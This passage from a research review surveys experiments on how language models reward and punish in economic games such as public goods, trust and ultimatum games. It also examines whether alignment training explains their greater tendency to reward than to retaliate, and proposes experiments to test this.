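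All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishing were about 12 times as high for o3-mini as for people, about 35 times as high for GPT-3.5 and about 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished 30 per cent of the time, these three models would punish 83, 94 and 95 per cent of the time.

People punished more as the division became more unequal. The models' punishment rose sharply as soon as the division was unequal, and they punished a 16–14 split about as readily as a 20–10 split. Punishing a 16–14 split leaves the players with 0 and 14, so a dislike of inequality can't explain it. The models behaved more as if they were enforcing a rule against unequal splits. The price of punishing also affected them less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

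Nobody had harmed these observers, so the punishment they imposed doesn't count as negative reciprocity. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested the same models as both victims and bystanders, 100 times in each role. In the victim's version, both players start with 100 points and can give 50, which the experimenter doubles. The model is told that it gave and its partner didn't, which leaves it with 50 points and its partner with 200. In the bystander's version, one player takes points from another, gaining 30 while the victim loses 50. In both versions, the model can give up 6 points to take 30 from the offender.

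| | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Punished as a victim | Punished as a bystander | Minimum acceptable offer out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 95% | 13% | 98% | 10 |
| **o1** | 16% | 4% | 59% | 7 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash** | 96% | 100% | 100% | 9 |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking** | 3% | 74% | 81% | 8 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 3% | 90% | 95% | 10 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 0% | 79% | 100% | 22 |

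(GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek-V3 came out in 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. The second model in each pair from the same developer is the reasoning model.)

Gemini 2.0 Flash always punished, whether it was the victim or a bystander. Every other model punished more often as a bystander than as a victim. The difference was 85 percentage points for GPT-4o, so whether it seems punitive or forgiving depends on which role a researcher tests.

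It isn't clear that the role itself made the difference. The bystander responds to a theft, while the victim responds to a partner who only failed to give. The bystander also has 100 points, twice as many as the victim, and can punish until it has 94 points and the thief has 100. The victim remains far behind whatever it does. An experiment with the same offence and the same final earnings in both roles would show whether models defend others more readily than themselves.

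### Whom the models punish

Punishing someone in a group is retaliation only if that person has done something unkind. *Level-k Players* reports one of the few experiments that recorded who was punished. It used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of models from 2024.

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, groups of four agents played ten rounds of a public goods game in which each token an agent spent on punishment took three from its target. The first two columns of figures below show the change in punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed, so a positive number means that more generous agents received more punishment. The last column shows the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

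| Size of model (billions of parameters) | Extra punishment per token, all rounds | Extra punishment per token, first round | Punished, then punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| **1.5** | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| **3** | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| **7** | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| **14** | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| **32** | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Three of the models punished generous agents more than stingy ones. When people do this, they may be taking revenge for earlier punishment. But the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters did it in the first round, before anyone had punished them. Only the largest model clearly directed its punishment at low contributors over the whole game.

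The near-zero correlations in the last column suggest that being punished didn't make these models punish more. However, the agents never learned who had punished them, so the experiment could detect only a general tendency to punish more after being punished, not revenge on a particular agent. The program that read the models' answers also recorded unreadable ones as zero punishment, which could weaken a real correlation.

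The option to punish lowered these groups' final-round contributions by between 0.25 and 2.3 tokens, whereas it raised them by about 12 in the human experiment used for comparison. Bin Tareaf similarly found that it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, by up to half of the amount agents could contribute. Contributions also fell more in groups that spent more on punishment. Badly aimed punishment could cause this pattern, but a collapse in contributions would also give agents more reasons to punish.

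### Turning down low offers

The same models look much less vengeful in the ultimatum game. In Li and Shirado's experiment, the models' average minimum acceptable offer was between 7 and 22 points out of 100. The median student in Kosfeld and colleagues' surveys demanded 50.

Gemini 2.0 Flash's willingness to retaliate depended heavily on the task. As a victim, it punished its partner in all 100 trials, but in the ultimatum game it would on average accept as little as 9 points out of 100. The number of points it had to give up doesn't easily explain this. A victim gives up 6 points to take 30 from the partner, while a responder who rejects an offer of 8 gives up 8 points and deprives the proposer of 92. As a victim, the model may have reacted to the partner's failure to return its generosity, which has no equivalent in the ultimatum game. It may also have learned from textbooks that a rational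 responder accepts any positive offer.

Even when a model consistently accepts or rejects offers, its choices may have little to do with forgiveness or resentment. Bin Tareaf gave each model a fixed range of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. Qwen3-8B accepted all of them, while Qwen1.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B rejected almost all of them, including equal splits, which are not unkind.

He then changed the rules so that a responder who rejected an offer received 40 points. A responder who understood this and cared about money would reject offers below 40 and accept those above it. Only one of the twelve models, a small reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, did so reliably. Qwen3-8B still accepted 10 points when it could have had 40 by rejecting. If a model's choices don't change in response to such a large change in its own payoff, we can infer little about its willingness to retaliate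 from its acceptance of a low offer in the ordinary game.

### Returning trust

There is less evidence on positive reciprocity, and most of it is older. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, had ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard play trust games between November 2023 and January 2024. In the one-round version, each player started with 12 points, and the second player could return some of her own 12 as well as points she had received. The three models returned between 23 and 32 per cent of their points on average, while the people in an earlier experiment, all women, returned 17 per cent.

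If the first player sends 8 points, which triple to 24, the second player, who already has 12, holds 36 and must return 22 per cent for the first to break even. At these average rates, the first player would gain at least a little by trusting any of the models but would lose by trusting a person.

But a high average may reflect steady generosity rather than reciprocity, and the models adjusted their returns only slightly to how much the other player had trusted them. In a six-round game, people raised the share they returned by about 3 percentage points when the first player sent 10 percentage points more of her money. Claude raised it by 1 point, Bard by 0.3, and ChatGPT-4 showed no clear change. Claude's and Bard's responses were weaker or negative in a version that could end early. Each model also made the moves for both players, several games at a time, which was closer to writing an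 account of a game than to responding to someone who had trusted it.

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) showed 20 newer models five earlier results and had them predict what share a second player would return. The researchers used each prediction to generate new results, showed those to the model, and repeated the process until the predictions settled. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to what people return, which averages 37 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower shares.

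GPT-5.2 could predict low returns from others and still return a lot itself. Yan and colleagues compared predictions with a model's own returns only for GPT-4.1. A formula based on its predictions correlated with its returns at 0.82, but so did the same formula based on human data, so the predictions added very little.

Models can also respond to kindness by contributing more. Li and Shirado put two GPT-4o agents and two o1 agents in a group for ten rounds of a public goods game. GPT-4o began by contributing 95 per cent of the time and o1 about 20 per cent. GPT-4o's rate then fell and o1's rose until the two were nearly equal, at below 50 per cent. So GPT-4o did withdraw cooperation from free riders, although it seldom paid to punish someone who had failed to return its generosity. The o1 agents seem to have responded to their partners' contributions, though they may have hoped to profit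 from further cooperation.

The largest Qwen 2.5 model's stated contributions likewise rose by between 0.5 and 0.7 tokens for every extra token the others contributed, about as much as those of human conditional cooperators. Yet the model showed almost no tendency to punish after being punished. This suggests that a model can match others' contributions without retaliating, but the contribution figure, like the reciprocity index, doesn't separate rewarding from withdrawing.

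### What a change of wording can do

Experiments may disagree partly because their instructions differ. Liu and colleagues asked people and models to rate their emotions before deciding whether to punish. When they left this question out, punishment fell, and it fell more in GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 than in people. The question therefore exaggerated how much more punitive these three models were than people. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models use something like emotion to guide decisions, but the question may just draw a model's attention to the unfairness.

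How much language models reward is at least as easy to change as how much they punish. Ou and colleagues found that the models returned between 0 and 17 per cent in the one-round trust game when told to play selfishly, and between 37 and 50 per cent when told to play unselfishly. These instructions made about twice as much difference as the choice of model. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o write out 15 reasoning steps before acting, its cooperation in a public goods game fell from 96 to 33 per cent.

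Even prompt changes that carry no information can alter models' behavior. When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. In the Qwen 2.5 experiment, calling the same sanction a "punishment", a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" changed contributions, though with no consistent pattern, and also changed which agents the models targeted.

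Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether their results held under different wording by rewriting the game as a story about a community project. Llama 3.3 70B still contributed almost everything, and o1-mini still often contributed little. But the researchers report only contributions and the choice of group for this version, so it is unclear whether the preference for rewards would also hold.

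### Four models and four types

Reasoning seems to reduce generosity more consistently than it reduces punishment. In Li and Shirado's experiment, the reasoning model in each pair cooperated less than its counterpart from the same developer. This was also true of a fourth pair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The reasoning models also punished less as victims, but DeepSeek's and Claude's reasoning models punished more as bystanders and demanded more in the ultimatum game.

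This could help explain why some of the reasoning models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment had higher ratios of punishments to rewards than most other models. The reasoning models may simply have rewarded less. The o3-mini agent that saw no reason to punish also gave no rewards, so o3-mini's ratio of 0.71 may rest on very few decisions.

The newest models whose punishment these researchers measured were the Qwen3 models, released in April 2025. GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast are more recent, but Yan and colleagues measured only their predictions. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 reward or punish.

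The tendencies to reward and to punish can separate in language models, as they do in people. Li and Shirado's six models include some that do both, some that only reward, some that only punish, and some that do neither. Evolutionary theorists usually don't consider all four combinations.

| | Usually punished as a victim | Rarely punished as a victim |
|---|---|---|
| **Usually cooperated** | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o |
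| **Rarely cooperated** | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | o1 |

GPT-4o resembles Ruth, and DeepSeek-R1, which never cooperated but punished 79 per cent of the time, resembles Omar. The resemblance is loose because players in this prisoner's dilemma moved at the same time and cooperating repaid nobody. Across the six models, cooperating and punishing as a victim correlated at −0.14. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.86 to 0.76, even if we treat models from the same developer as unrelated. But four of the six models are in the top right and bottom left cells, which would be empty if a single trait made models both cooperate and punish.

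## Whether alignment training causes the difference

GPT-4o usually cooperated but rarely paid to punish a partner who had let it down, which is much how people might want a polite assistant to behave. Its training may be the reason. A language model begins as a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Developers usually then train it on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. After that, people compare pairs of the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. The result is called an aligned model.

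According to the alignment hypothesis, people prefer helpful and conciliatory answers, so training on their approval raises positive reciprocity and lowers negative reciprocity.

### What the hypothesis assumes

The hypothesis holds only if raters prefer forgiving answers to vengeful ones, which is plausible for ordinary conversation. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) similarly predicts that people will be less willing to let a language model reject an ultimatum game offer on someone's behalf than to let a person reject one. But raters might still approve of punishing someone who has hurt a third person. Training could then produce a model like GPT-4o, which punished far more often as a bystander than as a victim.

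A mild preference among raters could have a large effect. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, give a formula for the ideal result of this kind of training. For a choice between two answers, it implies

odds after training = odds before training × e^(difference in approval ÷ β)

where β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Suppose a base model retaliates 40 per cent of the time, forgiving scores one point higher than retaliating, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of forgiving by 7.4, and retaliation falls to 8 per cent. A base model that retaliated only 5 per cent of the time would end up at 0.7 per cent. Both aligned models would look forgiving, but the second was forgiving before anyone trained it.

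This explanation also requires the effect to carry over from conversations to games. A model that has learned to be gracious to rude users may still treat a question about tokens as a maths problem.

The assumption that approval raises positive reciprocity is the weakest one, because raters may like kindness to everyone. If training raises what a model spends on rewarding neutral partners from 1 token to 3, and kind partners from 2 tokens to 3.5, the model becomes more generous, but its positive score, the difference between the two amounts, falls from 1 to 0.5. Approval could therefore reduce both positive and negative reciprocity.

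### Other explanations

Models might reward more than they punish for reasons unrelated to approval. The text they learn from may already favour kindness, in which case base models should show the same preference.

Models may also recognise famous experiments. Inducing sadness or disgust made most models reject more unfair offers, as it does in people, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) suggests that this may be because their training data describe such findings. The wording of the options can also affect what models choose. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, found that three large models cooperated in all 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma when they had to answer without reasoning. Removing the game's name didn't change this, but replacing the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" with neutral labels did. This effect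 of wording is compatible with the alignment hypothesis, since approval training may make models favour the word "Cooperate".

Li and Shirado's comparisons suggest that reasoning training may make models more self-interested. It may also make them more responsive to their partners. *SODE* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models hardly distinguished between generous and extortionate partners, while reasoning models adapted moderately. Prompting a model to play selfishly or unselfishly also greatly changes how much it returns.

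Comparing different companies' models can't separate these explanations, because the models differ in their original training text, size, example answers, raters and reasoning training. In *M-CARE* (2026), both players cooperated in every round of Mistral 7B's and EXAONE 3.5 8B's matches, but in only 53 per cent of rounds in Llama 3.1 8B's. *M-CARE* concludes that cooperation doesn't come purely from approval training. That may be right, but any of the other differences could explain these results, and *M-CARE* recommends comparing versions of the same model before and after that training.

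Even a very stable difference between companies' models may not come from alignment training. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the price and strength of punishment, Llama 3.3 70B still contributed over 90 per cent of its tokens and o1-mini less than a third. That gap could come from anything that distinguishes the two models.

### Predicting what people do

The largest comparison of base and aligned models tested how well they predict people's decisions. Shapira and colleagues used 120 pairs of models, each pair from one developer, and 10,050 decisions that people had made while bargaining, negotiating, judging a seller's claims or playing one of two repeated games. For each decision, they gave a model the rules and the history so far and recorded the probability it assigned to each option. They then calculated how strongly these probabilities correlated with people's choices.

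Base models predicted better than aligned models in 213 of the 235 comparisons with usable results. With identical prompts, base models still predicted better about five times as often as aligned models did, so prompt format doesn't explain their advantage. The advantage depended much more on the number of rounds.

| | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining, first round** | 32 | 61 |
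| **Bargaining, later rounds** | 82 | 4 |
| **Negotiation, first round** | 33 | 39 |
| **Negotiation, later rounds** | 56 | 1 |
| **Persuasion, first round** | 23 | 30 |
| **Persuasion, later rounds** | 31 | 8 |
| **Games played only once** | 14 | 57 |
| **Choices between lotteries** | 28 | 62 |

Aligned models are therefore worse at only some tasks. Shapira and colleagues argue that alignment leads models to expect the behaviour people endorse, and that the models therefore fail to predict retaliation and other responses that develop as people interact.

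This supports the alignment hypothesis only indirectly, because predicting retaliation is different from retaliating. Ruth could predict that Omar would pursue his landlord, although she would never do so herself. Similarly, a model that tends to retaliate might be bad at predicting when people take revenge.

The results don't show that aligned models predict too little retaliation. Suppose people reject 60 per cent of insulting offers and 20 per cent of decent ones, while one model predicts 30 and 10 per cent and another predicts 90 and 50 per cent. The two models' predictions correlate equally well with people's decisions, although the first model's are far too low and the second's far too high. Comparing the average predicted and actual rejection rates for each kind of offer would show whether aligned models predict too little rejection or too much.

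It is also unclear whether alignment moves predictions towards kindness, since aligned models may have learned textbook answers as much as they have learned to be kind. In the games played once, their predictions correlated more strongly with the Nash equilibrium than base models' predictions did (0.41 against 0.28 on average). In that equilibrium, each player does what is best for herself given what the others do, which in a prisoner's dilemma means defecting.

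Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, found a similar loss of accuracy outside economic games. They tested models on about 26 million responses from 208,021 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. Instruction-tuned models predicted people's responses slightly less accurately than their base models did, by 0.11 standard deviations on average, and reasoning models by 0.14. In the Qwen family, the gap for instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

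The loss was largest in tasks about language and reasoning, so it may have little to do with revenge. Base models may be better at continuing a pattern in a long record of someone's choices. That would explain why they start to outperform aligned models after the first round in Shapira and colleagues' games, and why they do well on Binz and colleagues' data, which are transcripts of whole experimental sessions.

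### Comparing versions of the same model

Studies of how models themselves play are more relevant. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen 2.5 in a public goods game. The instruction-tuned versions contributed more in the first round, apparently by about 5 tokens out of 20. But the wording of the prompts could account for some of the gap. Teo asked the instruction-tuned versions to decide how many of their tokens to contribute, whereas the base versions were given a sentence to complete about how many tokens a participant "places". A first-round contribution also can't be a response to anyone's kindness, and Teo reports punishment only for the instruction-tuned versions.

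Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Coopshift*, came closer to isolating the effect of approval. They tested seven families of models as base models, after training on example answers, and after a further stage of training. The further stage used preferences between answers in six families and reinforcement learning for mathematics in the seventh, DeepSeekMath. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds and could see the last 40. The table shows how often they contributed in the public goods game, averaged over four levels of return.

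| | Base model | After example answers | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OLMo 3 7B** | 10% | 7% | 13% |
| **SmolLM2 1.7B** | 100% | 38% | 36% |
| **Zephyr 7B** | 48% | 54% | 89% |
| **Tülu 3 8B** | 98% | 38% | 30% |
| **InternLM2 7B** | 37% | 39% | 46% |
| **Nemotron-Cascade 8B** | 16% | 53% | 41% |
| **DeepSeekMath 7B** | 99% | 36% | 4% |
| **Average** | 58% | 38% | 37% |

On average, training made the models less cooperative in the public goods game, the opposite of what the alignment hypothesis predicts. This average is misleading because three base models contributed almost every time, no matter how much a contribution returned, which looks more like a fixed response than kindness. In the other four families, the final version contributed more than the base model, although OLMo's increase was small. This increase may be particular to the public goods game, since in a three-player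 prisoner's dilemma six of the seven families ended up less cooperative than their base models.

The change from the second column of figures to the third is the best test of approval training. Contributions rose in three of the six families trained on preferences and fell in the other three.

DeepSeekMath's fall from 36 to 4 per cent fits the idea that reasoning training promotes self-interest. But Liu and colleagues followed Nemotron-Cascade through four more stages, and its average cooperation across five games barely changed with mathematical training, going from 53 to 54 per cent.

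In the same five games, approval training raised Nemotron-Cascade's cooperation from 40 to 56 per cent in one-off decisions, where partners have no record, but lowered it from 45 to 39 per cent in the long games, where a record builds up.

The other model families also reacted to long records. Across all seven families, showing models 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after training on example answers and 11 points after the last stage of training. Most of this increase came from training on example answers, before any training on approval. If training made models forgiving, we might expect a long record to matter less after training.

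However, each version played against copies of itself, so a single defection could set off many others. Liu and colleagues therefore gave every version the same invented histories, including one in which the partners always cooperated and another in which they defected while the model cooperated. This nearly tests responses to kind and unkind partners, but the published results average over all the histories. The models also had no way to pay to punish anyone. No published experiment seems to have compared how successive versions of a model both reward and punish.

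### An experiment that could isolate approval

Such an experiment would test one model at successive stages of training, using the two-score test described earlier, in which rewarding and punishing cost the same. The experimenters would fix the partners' behaviour in advance so that no version could provoke worse treatment than another. The competing explanations predict different results.

| If models reward more than they punish because of... | Expected result |
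|---|---|
| **Approval training** | the difference appears or grows mainly at the approval stage |
| **Kindness in human text** | the base model already shows the difference |
| **Recognising famous experiments** | the difference shrinks when the rules are unfamiliar and the labels neutral |
| **Reasoning training** | the difference changes mainly at the reasoning stage |
| **The prompt** | the difference depends on the wording more than on the stage |

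Base models are hard to test because they continue text instead of answering questions. In Shapira and colleagues' study, the base models gave about 90 per cent of their probability to valid decisions when the prompt ended with a half-completed data entry, but less than 10 per cent with some looser endings. All versions should receive the same structured prompt. The experiment should also include a condition in which spending tokens doesn't affect the partner. A model that still spends tokens to "punish" in that condition probably hasn't understood the game.

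One family of models wouldn't be enough, because the effect of the last stage varied widely between families in Liu and colleagues' public goods game. Even with seven families, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change extends about 19 percentage points in each direction.

Successive stages may also differ in their topics and kinds of task, as well as in what raters approve of. A stricter experiment would train two copies of the same model version on the same questions, with raters favouring forgiving answers for one copy and firm answers for the other. If the copies then had different negative scores but the same positive score, approval would have changed how readily the model punishes without changing how readily it rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) takes a related approach by fine-tuning agents towards particular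 preferences, and its games include a sequential prisoner's dilemma, a trust game and an ultimatum game.
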